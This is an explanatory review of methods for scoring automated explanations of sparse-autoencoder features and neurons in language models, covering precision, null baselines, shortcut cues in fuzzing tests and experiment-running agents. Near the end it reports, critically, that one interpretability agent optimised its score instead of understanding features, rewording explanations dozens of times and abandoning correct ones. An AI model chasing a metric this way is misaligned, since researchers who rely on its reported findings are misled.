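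Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the test with real broader categories instead of randomly added labels. This matters because real explainers write "animals" instead of "dogs", and the extra inputs resemble the correct ones. The researchers also scored correct and incorrect explanations of neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation separated the two best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation with top-and-random sampling. However, neurons in a final layer may not be typical, and the researchers consider passing the two checks necessary but not sufficient.

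A better metric doesn't help if the sample stays the same. Suppose we score "the word 'stop'" with F1 on 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages. We should expect about nine false alarms, for a precision of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.96, but the true F1 is 0.18. The sample makes activating passages look as common as non-activating ones, so false alarms seem rare compared with hits.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can oversample activating inputs and then correct for it. In the example, we would multiply the false-alarm rate among the non-activating passages by 9,900, their true number. But with only 20 such passages in the sample, one false alarm gives an estimated precision of 0.17, two give 0.09 and none gives 1. The correction removes the bias on average, but the estimate for any one explanation is still very unreliable when the sample is small.

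### Why rare features make it worse

The "stop" feature fires on 1% of passages, which is high for an SAE feature. Paulo and colleagues put the activating contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant ones. Suppose there are a million passages, but the feature still fires on 100 and "the word 'stop'" still covers 1,000. Precision and F1 stay at 0.10 and 0.18, but balanced accuracy rises from 0.955 to 0.9995 because almost all the additional passages are easy to reject.

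In general, if a feature fires on a share g of inputs, and an explanation covers all of them and m times as many inputs in total, then

balanced accuracy = 1 − (m − 1) × g / (2 × (1 − g))

while precision is simply 1/m. The penalty for covering too much therefore shrinks as g does. In the Extra Labels test, m is 2. For a neuron that fires on 10% of inputs, doubling the coverage costs 0.056. At 1% it costs 0.005, and at 0.1% only 0.0005, which is too small to count as a drop in the test. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of imbalance was the main reason metrics failed. On neurons that fired on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall noticeably lowered the score of a perfect explanation with extra labels.

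Gao and colleagues expect the problem to grow with larger SAEs. They wanted to measure precision directly but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. Most of the passages the simulator has to process are unrelated to the explanation. If "stop" appears in one passage out of a thousand, a scorer would have to read about 1,000 random passages to find one that contains it.

One compromise is to use a less expressive kind of explanation that takes less compute, based on a method called Neuron to Graph. The method takes a passage that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones matter. This produces a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards. A computer can search for these patterns without a language model, which makes testing precision practical. One feature had a precision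 of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had only 0.06 and 0.05. A list of patterns would suit the "stop" feature well, but it can't express an idea such as "sarcasm", so the method avoids the problem for simple features without solving it for explanations in English.

### Close negatives

We can expose an over-general explanation more efficiently by choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. In the example, these close negatives are passages with "stop" in other contexts. They are easy to choose when we already know the right explanation, but for an unfamiliar feature we need another way to find them.

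Counterexamples can come from text that activates neighbouring features. EleutherAI tried this, using SAE features with directions similar to that of the feature under study. But similar features often fire on the same text, so some of these counterexamples may activate the feature under study too, and so not be true negatives. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem, and put the results in an appendix.

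McCann proposes a version called discrimination scoring, which avoids the overlap. For each feature, it finds the neighbours, which are the features that fire on the most similar sets of passages. It then pairs a passage that activates only the original feature with one that activates only a neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the first passage as the better match for the explanation. If both features respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" fits both passages and scores about 0.5, however well it does on ordinary detection. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. The proposal is untested, since McCann did not run it with a language model as the scorer.

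McCann also describes an approach by Ma and colleagues, who choose non-activating texts similar in meaning to the activating ones. This penalizes explanations that cover too much text, whereas discrimination scoring penalizes explanations that fit other features equally well, so an explanation could pass one test and fail the other.

Close negatives should supplement random passages rather than replace them. If every negative contains "stop", then "the word 'stop'" and "any text" both score 0.5, although the first is much more informative. Scores also depend on how close the negatives are. If half of them contain "stop", the broad explanation gets 0.75. A figure of 0.75 from one study and 0.95 from another may therefore reflect different negatives rather than different explanations. (Close negatives can also help an explainer that sees them before it writes.)

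### Generated text and feature sensitivity

We can have a language model write passages that fit the explanation and check whether the feature fires on them. Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", the model might write "The train made its last stop at noon", and the feature would not fire. The share of generated passages that activate the feature is an estimate of the explanation's precision, and we can get it without searching thousands of irrelevant passages for counterexamples.

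EleutherAI tried this on 300 explanations of GPT-2 SAE features, with ten generated examples for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the generated text did not activate the feature. EleutherAI thought that the explanations might lack important context, or that the generating model might be too weak. The result also depends on which phrases the model tends to write. If it often writes "don't stop", the broad explanation will pass.

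The explanation may instead be reasonable but the feature unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this by leaving the explanation out. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and have it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these on which it fires. In preliminary experiments, they also included automated descriptions in the prompt, but this made the new text less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting samples, they believed that some of the descriptions were too general and imprecise. This is evidence that over-general descriptions discard information in the examples, though it comes from an informal check and the study gives no figures for it.

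Most features in the main experiment had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Flaws in the generated text probably don't explain these low sensitivities. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

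These features fire on only some of the passages that look alike to a person, so any natural description of the examples would be too general. A better explainer might not be able to fix this. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a "math" feature doesn't fire on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature fires instead. An accurate label would be something like "mathematics except algebra", but the activating passages alone would contain little evidence of the exception.

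Sensitivity also falls as SAEs grow. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity dropped from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. So when explanations of a larger SAE seem less precise, the features themselves may be part of the reason.

### Separate scores for separate faults

A single number can't show whether an explanation is too broad, too narrow or simply about something else. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore give each explanation four scores:

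- Clarity measures whether text that a language model writes from the explanation activates the feature more strongly than random natural text does.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural passages that fit the explanation activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
- Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on passages that fit the explanation.
- Faithfulness measures whether artificially changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

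One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt", which is too general, as in the "stop" example. Clarity was low because text about belts in general did not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because few of the natural passages in the test mentioned any other kind of belt. When a description was much broader than the feature, responsiveness and purity fell too.

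Puri and colleagues also compared FADE with simulation scores, using descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth of neurons by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity. Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer on descriptions that did well in simulation, and Puri and colleagues think this is why it neglected the other qualities. If so, explainers trained on a biased score will learn to write the poor explanations it lets through.

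FADE also found lower clarity in larger SAEs. For the descriptions on Neuronpedia, average clarity was 0.43 with 16,000 features and 0.29 with 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts so finely that the explainer has trouble describing the exact one. That would produce many descriptions like "belt". But the lower sensitivity of features in larger SAEs would also reduce clarity, and these figures can't separate the two causes.

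Purity scores for individual features are also less stable than the averages suggest. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of activating examples accounted for 67% of the variation in purity scores in one model and 62% in another. A single low purity score is a reason to look at the feature again, but not enough to reject its explanation.

### Scores that favour narrow explanations

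The tests that best expose over-general explanations tend to reward narrow ones. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 1, although it misses 40 of the 100 activating passages. A generation test would not reveal these misses either, because the language model would write passages with "don't stop", the feature would fire on all of them, and "can't stop" would never be tested.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this bias is hard to remove. A generation test compares new text that fits the explanation with ordinary text that supposedly doesn't, but some of the ordinary text will fit too, unlabelled. To avoid penalizing good explanations for this, researchers use metrics that tolerate missing labels, but these can't penalize explanations that really do miss something. FADE's clarity score has the same bias. If ties count as half and the generated passages resemble natural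 ones, "'stop' after 'don't'" would get a clarity of about 0.99 and "the word 'stop'" only 0.09. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, then combining them in an F1 score, much as Huang and colleagues did.

But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which won't suit every reader. Some people see that a feature has fired and want to know what the text contains. For them, "the word 'stop'" is never wrong, because every activating passage contains the word, though it leaves out the detail about "don't" and "can't". Others want to predict when the feature will fire, perhaps to use it as an alarm. If they predict that it will fire whenever "stop" appears, they will be wrong nine times out of ten.

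A short, broad explanation can also be easier to use. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter explanations are generally more useful, and note that current scores ignore length. Someone searching a catalogue of a million features for those related to stopping would find this one under "stop", and could then read its examples. They might miss it if its label were narrow, and a fully accurate label might be too long to skim. EleutherAI similarly remarked that scoring the explanations people find good may require metrics other than detection and fuzzing. "Stop" could therefore be a good catalogue heading, as long as readers don't take its score of 0.955 to mean that the feature fires whenever the word appears.

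## Can a high score be earned without reading the explanation or training the model?

On some widely used tests, an explanation can score high even if it isn't read or the model isn't trained. A rule that only counts marked tokens gets higher fuzzing scores than language models that read the explanation, and explanations of features from networks with random weights often score about as well as explanations of features from trained ones. Researchers found this with null baselines, in which they removed what a score is meant to measure and checked whether the score fell. If the score stays high, it can't be good evidence of what they removed.

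*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging study in which a common method of analysis seemed to find activity in a dead salmon.) Researchers apply an interpretability method to the real network and record a score T. They then apply the same method to B randomized versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

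If none of 19 randomized networks scores as high as the real one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If four of them do, p is 5/20, or 0.25, so the real network's score is not unusual. A low p-value means that randomized networks rarely score this well. An over-general explanation could also pass this test, so a low p-value doesn't show that the explanation is informative.

The main experiments on automated explanations compare average scores instead of calculating p-values. Researchers have taken away the explanation, the training of the language model and the training of parts of the SAE. (For a verbalizer, the equivalent is to take away the activations and have a model answer from the text alone.)

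### Counting marks instead of reading

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tested how well a simple rule could do this using only the marks. Chen analysed the results of 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 activating passages of 17 tokens each and five non-activating passages. The scorers were language models, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

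The marks reveal the answer because the code that builds the test places them differently in the two kinds of passage. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one in that passage. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the code marks randomly chosen ones. It marks as many as the average number of tokens with any activation in an activating passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly activating tokens, which the code doesn't mark in the activating passages.

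Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 2, 10 and 4 on four tokens in every activating passage, and 0 on the rest. The code marks only the tokens with activations of 10 and 4, because the others are below 3. But it puts four marks in each non-activating passage, because four tokens are active in each activating passage. Anyone who notices this can get a perfect score by answering "yes" to passages with two marks and "no" to passages with four, without knowing what the feature responds to.

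In the tests that Chen analysed, non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the code gives to non-activating passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had the explanations.

This rule has an unfair advantage because it needs to be given the number of marks that non-activating passages get. Chen therefore tried another rule, which finds the largest number of marks in any passage of the test and gives "yes" for every passage with fewer. It scored 0.905, but Chen had thought of it after seeing the data, so it might have fitted those features by luck. To check, Chen preregistered an analysis and applied the unchanged rule to 500 other features. It scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. A rule that gives "yes" if all the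 marks are next to each other scored 0.913.

There is less evidence from other models. On 27 stored tests of features in Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses the number of marks scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794. The rule that doesn't use this number scored 0.837, but with so few tests, its difference from the language models could easily be due to chance. Neuronpedia also did not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction is probably right, because when Chen ran a fixed version of the scoring code on all 2,030 stored tests in the study, it reproduced both the marks and the order in which Neuronpedia had stored the passages.

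Other pipelines have similar problems. Chen built passages by following the current Delphi code. Every non-activating passage has a mark at the same position, while only 4.3% of activating passages do. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978. Simulation has a different shortcut on Neuronpedia's passages, because 91.3% of the activating ones have their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives a simulation score of 0.732.

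Even the original OpenAI data contain such a cue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those passages and 0 elsewhere gives an average score of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the explanations. GPT-4 did not have access to this order, so it could not have used the cue, but someone who knows only which five passages come first can exceed its average score.

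Scorers don't necessarily use a shortcut that a test allows. Chen found no sign that Gemini or Llama counted marks. Gemini may have used the marks' position, since it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was under four points and could be due to chance.

Chen then removed the cue by giving each non-activating passage the same pattern of marks as an activating passage. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, but Llama's average score changed by only 0.001. Llama must have earned its score some other way, presumably by reading the text and the explanation. So the original score may have been reasonable, but nobody could have known this from the score alone.

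### Shuffled explanations

A more direct way to test whether a score depends on the explanation is to swap explanations between features. The same scorer sees the same passages, but with an explanation written for a different feature. If the content of the explanation matters, the score should drop sharply.

Chen ran this control on new passages without the position cue. For each of 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from web text, usually five that activated the feature and five random ones. The strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window, so predicting activation at the middle token scored only 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, as the scorer, the averages were 0.194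 and 0.019.

On these passages, then, a scorer needs the right explanation to do well. The result was very different when Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's stored passages. With explanations, the model scored 0.526 on features it had not seen in training. A version trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as much. Most of what the model learned was therefore about the passages in general, and a score of 0.5 on them would be weak evidence that an explanation is good.

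The shuffled control is easy to pass, though. A randomly chosen explanation is usually about a different subject, so even an over-general explanation such as "the word 'stop'" would score higher. We could make the control harder by swapping in the explanation of a similar feature, such as one that fires on "stop" in "bus stop".

Chen's results cast doubt on how high the scores are, but do not show that published rankings are wrong. If a shortcut raised every feature's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. To test whether the shortcut affects the ranking, Chen had Jev score the 49 features on both Neuronpedia's passages and the new ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and the ranking on Neuronpedia's passages had a correlation of 0.51 with the scores from predicting the middle token. Chen had decided in advance to call the shortcut harmful only if the second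 correlation was clearly higher than the first, and it was not.

This is only weakly reassuring, because we still don't know how sensitive the test is. Chen also planted a position cue in real text to see whether the test would detect harm, and it never did in 200 attempts at each of several settings. But the planted cue hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect. Scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages than on the new ones (0.478 against 0.331), but a follow-up experiment indicated that this was due to the shorter passages rather than the centred activations.

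Chen also looked at a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE with 131,000 features had a fuzzing score 0.03 higher than the one with 16,000, but the counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE. Counting marks would therefore have made the published difference smaller, so this shortcut can't explain it.

Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that does not use the explanation, tested on the same passages. The score counts as evidence for the explanation only if the real explanation scores higher than that rule and a shuffled explanation does not. By this standard, the 0.838 on Neuronpedia's stored tests is not evidence for the explanations, though they may still be good.

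### Leaving out the explanation on purpose

Researchers sometimes want to score a feature rather than its explanation. A low detection score might mean that the feature has no clear pattern, or that the explainer described a clear pattern badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates these possibilities by scoring features without explanations.

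Their main test is intruder detection. A person or language model reads five passages and tries to pick the intruder, the only one that activates other features but not the one being tested. Guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 SAE features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well and badly on roughly the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its scores and theirs.

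The test also avoids the most obvious version of the counting problem. It marks random tokens in the intruder, and the number of marks matches the average in the activating passages, rounded down. The pattern of marks may still be a cue, because random marks are more likely to be scattered, while a feature often fires on several tokens in a row.

These results suggest that people can recognise many features without a written description. Paulo and Belrose go further and question whether an interpretable feature needs to have a short description. If it doesn't, a trivial explanation may sometimes result from the format rather than the explainer, because the pattern a reader picks up from examples may not fit into one sentence.

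Spotting an intruder doesn't require an exact understanding of the feature. If four passages contain "don't stop" or "can't stop" and the intruder is about gardening, noticing the word "stop" is enough. Intruder detection therefore has the same weakness as detection with random negatives.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether scores depend on what a network has learned by removing that learning. They trained SAEs on five versions of each of several Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.

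| Version | What the network contains |
|---|---|
| Trained | The normal weights after training |
| Step 0 | The model's own random weights from before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | New random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained embeddings kept |
| Noise control | The trained weights, but with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token |

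The re-randomized versions are useful because weights can grow a lot during training. With only step 0 for comparison, we could mistake the effect of larger weights for the effect of learning.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them and score the explanations, and measured AUC on fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest model, the gap between trained and random versions was wider because the random versions scored relatively low. The results were similar when the researchers changed the SAEs' size or trained some of them on ten times as much text.

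Comparing the noise control with the random networks shows that consistent input mattered more than training for the average score. The control's weights are fully trained, but its features are almost impossible to explain because the same word never enters the network in the same form twice. In the random networks, which have learned nothing, a word such as "papers" always enters as the same vector, and the features are easy to explain.

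### How a random network keeps the structure of its text

It may seem odd that a random network has explainable features at all. Heap and colleagues give a possible reason. Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of a few directions d, each multiplied by an amount z:

x = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃ + …

A simple random layer multiplies x by a matrix W of random numbers. The result is

W·x = z₁·(W·d₁) + z₂·(W·d₂) + z₃·(W·d₃) + …

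The multiplication changes the directions but not the amounts. If d₁ stood for the word "papers", W·d₁ now does, and an SAE can find it there. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps still preserved sparse structure, and sometimes seemed to increase it. They did not determine which effect matters more in full-sized random networks.

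An explanation can be true of a feature but reflect only the text that researchers ran through the network. One feature in the untrained (step 0) version of the largest model activated on "papers" in all three of its strongest passages. The explainer wrote that the word often refers to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. This is accurate and could help someone predict where the feature fires. But the network hadn't learned anything about documents, or even that "papers" is a word. The explainer supplied the meaning from its own knowledge of English.

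Explainers can also make such features look more abstract than they are. Another random feature activated most strongly on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labeled it as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. It labeled a feature that fired on "small" as "adjectives describing size", along with nouns described by their size. Other passages given to the explainer may have supported these labels, but "the word 'small'" would better fit the passages where the second feature was most active. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that a random network had a concept of authority.

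### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features than random ones, even when the scores were the same. As a rough measure of this, they calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Take the passages used to write the explanation, and let pᵢ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. The token entropy is then

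H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + p₃·log₂ p₃ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all the activation is on "papers" and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight different tokens.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. Features of the random networks usually had lower entropy, and it did not rise in the same way. The average explanation scores did not show this difference.

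In random networks, explanations tended to score worse for features with higher entropy, meaning those that fired on a wider range of tokens. This tendency was weaker in the trained network, where some high-entropy features still had a single explanation that scored well. These features are the best evidence in the study that training produced something the random networks lacked.

Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The noise control had the highest entropy because its features fired on unrelated tokens. Low entropy can also be misleading. A feature that fires only on "stop", and only after "don't" or "can't", has an entropy of 0, the same as a feature that fires on every "stop", because entropy doesn't measure the context that the first feature depends on.

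### What the random networks do not show

Bricken and colleagues had already compared a trained one-layer language model with a random one in 2023, and explanation scores distinguished the two. The features they could interpret in the random model mostly fired on single tokens, and they could not make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone provides. This is compatible with the newer results, because Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small. They suspect that scores rise with model size because larger models get larger SAEs, whose features are more specific and easier to classify.

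The kind of data may also matter. Heap and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on chess games, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They point out that text already comes in interpretable units, since a word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to any single part of the input. A network has to compute it, so a random network has no easy way to get a high score.

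Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. They don't conclude that features of trained networks are meaningless. They also note that preserving the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation, and an explanation of it can be faithful.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE can also contribute structure of its own, so a further baseline is to keep the trained language model and make part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma 2 2B. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each feature adds to the sum. The researchers restricted one or the other:

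| SAE | What stays random | What training can change | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | Everything | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay near their random starting points | The encoder, and the directions within limits | 0.79 |
| Frozen decoder | All directions | The encoder | 0.57 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine where features fire | The activation thresholds and the directions | 0.48 |

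The last column gives the share of variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. In the soft-frozen version, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn up to about 37 degrees.

To score explanations, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then judged 50 activating passages and 50 random non-activating ones. Accuracy averaged 0.87 for the random baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Some features of the restricted SAEs even had abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

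This near-match comes from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. Training can freely change its encoder, which determines the firing pattern that the explanation describes. Training can also change its directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely unrelated direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore give a soft-frozen feature a large part of a meaningful direction.

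Korznikov and colleagues argue that the restriction is severe. They calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any of the SAE's 73,728 directions could turn far enough to match a given meaningful direction exactly. But a feature may not need an exact match to fire on sensible passages. Their better argument is that ordinary, fully trained SAEs may also rely on small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of its training, one ordinary SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

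The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for explanations because random weights determine where its features fire. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so scores do fall when the encoder isn't trained. But that is still about 22,000 of the 73,728 features, so someone who browsed only the best-scoring explanations would find plenty of convincing examples. The features also receive activations from a trained language model, so a sensible label could describe something that the model learned but the SAE did not.

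Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors, each made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were much more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the directions they were made from.

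On real activations, the fully trained SAEs still explained more variance than the baselines in all 30 statistical tests, and did significantly better in about two thirds of the tests on identifying concepts and on changing facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that a new type of SAE should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin.

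### How large a gap is large enough?

A difference like the one between 0.87 and 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores change for unimportant reasons. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this by varying the text collection, the random choice of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. On every metric, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia 160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

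Average scores were fairly stable. For Pythia 160M, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. But that range is about as large as the gap in scores between the soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used the same pipeline for both SAEs, so a change of text can't explain their gap, although it could explain a gap of that size between two studies with different pipelines.

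Scores for individual features were much less stable. To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within features)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when a setting changes, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's score under one setting barely predicts its score under another. When only the choice of examples changed, the ICC for simulation on Pythia 160M was about 0, and for detection it was 0.18. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Comparing a single feature's score with a null baseline therefore requires several draws for each.

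Another way to check whether scores depend on what an explanation says is to reword it and score it again. Detection scores stayed consistent, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. The ICCs for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27, although the reworded explanations were very similar in meaning. Fuzzing scores for single features may therefore depend too much on wording to measure how much an explanation tells the reader.

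Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with different random examples before comparing SAEs. They describe this as a test of reliability, and it can't replace a null baseline because, as Chen points out, a cue present under every setting adds no variation. If the code always puts too many marks in non-activating passages, a rule that counts marks will get the same high score every time.

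## Do agents that run experiments find more than the obvious?

Agents that run experiments sometimes find more than the obvious, but in the two fullest comparisons they scored no better on average than a one-shot explainer. These results don't settle whether the agents found more, because extra findings added little to the scores. One comparison used detection and fuzzing, on which an obvious label can score well. The other compared the agent's answers with published ones, which a language model may remember or guess.

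A one-shot explainer given passages where a feature fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" has no way to check whether it also fires on "the bus stop". An agent can write that phrase and run it through the network, much as MAIA does with images. It can also look for counterexamples to its hypothesis, or amplify the feature and see how the network's output changes.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept and had them search 131,072 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B for the one that represents it best. For "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. An explainer that had seen only those sentences would probably have labelled the feature "cats". Opus 5 then tried words that merely contain the letters "cat", and the feature fired at 44.00 on "copycat killer" and at 24.54 on "catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that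 the feature detects the letters rather than the animal, and chose a better one.

### An agent with a researcher's tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the faults they had found in Delphi's explanations. It studied SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the automated explanations. The agent could read passages that activated a feature weakly or not at all, as well as those that activated it most strongly. It could test a hypothesis on four kinds of new text: text that should activate the feature, text that should not, pairs that differ only in the relevant element, and text designed to break the hypothesis. It could also list the tokens that a feature makes more likely, and steer the model by amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model generates text.

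The agent could score and revise its drafts. It could also save notes, because it tended to forget early findings during long runs. Each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. These are the average scores on 27 features:

| Test | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
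|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Features won | 13 | 13 | 1 |

(The embedding test measures how similar in meaning an explanation is to each passage. The summary of the study compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the 58% is for detection alone. The comparable figure is 67.6%.)

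With so few features, the 2.2-point difference between the agent and Delphi doesn't show that either is better. In separate runs on features that Delphi had explained badly, the agent explained some of them better. It correctly identified the television feature that Delphi had attributed to "on", and it correctly linked another to paragraph breaks. Parkhamchuk and Payne found its explanations shorter and more readable than Delphi's. It also made different mistakes, tending to be too specific where Delphi was vaguely correct.

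The agent often tried to raise its score rather than understand the feature. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times to gain 2% without running another experiment. In other runs, it found a correct explanation but kept revising until it had a worse one. It rarely used steering, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne added it for the roughly 15% of features that are best explained by their effect on the output. Steering results don't improve detection or fuzzing scores.

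As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations drifted toward Delphi's style, because the scorer gave that style higher scores. They also cite a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's scores and Delphi's as a sign of this drift. The correlation is weaker evidence, because two quite different methods would also have correlated scores if some features are easier to explain with any method.

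A simple script eventually beat both methods by trying several strategies and keeping the explanation with the highest score. Its higher average may not mean that its explanations were better, because scores for individual features vary a lot by chance, and picking the highest of several raises the average even if the explanations are equally good.

### Why did the human experts score lowest?

It would be surprising if experts with better tools understood the features less well than Delphi. Instead, the scorer may handle detailed explanations badly, the features may have no clean explanation, or the experts may have been wrong about these particular features.

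The clearest case is a feature that Delphi labelled "The phrase 'so far'". That label scored 97.5% on detection, while the human explanation scored 59%. The human explanation said that the feature fires on the first word of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits this explanation, so if the scorer had applied both correctly, the human explanation could only have scored lower because of extra false alarms. If half the test passages were non-activating, 77% of those would have to contain "thus far" or "to date" to account for the 38.5-point gap. This is hardly possible with ordinary text, so the scorer must have misapplied the human explanation.

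The low score therefore isn't evidence for or against the feature firing on "thus far" and "to date". A few test sentences would show whether it does. If so, the human explanation is more informative than Delphi's label, because nobody could have guessed this from the label.

For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the experts' explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The experts described the feature's effect on the next word, so a scorer can use their explanation only indirectly, by judging which passages lead up to such a word. To test the experts' explanation directly, we would have to amplify the feature and check whether the model writes more about applications.

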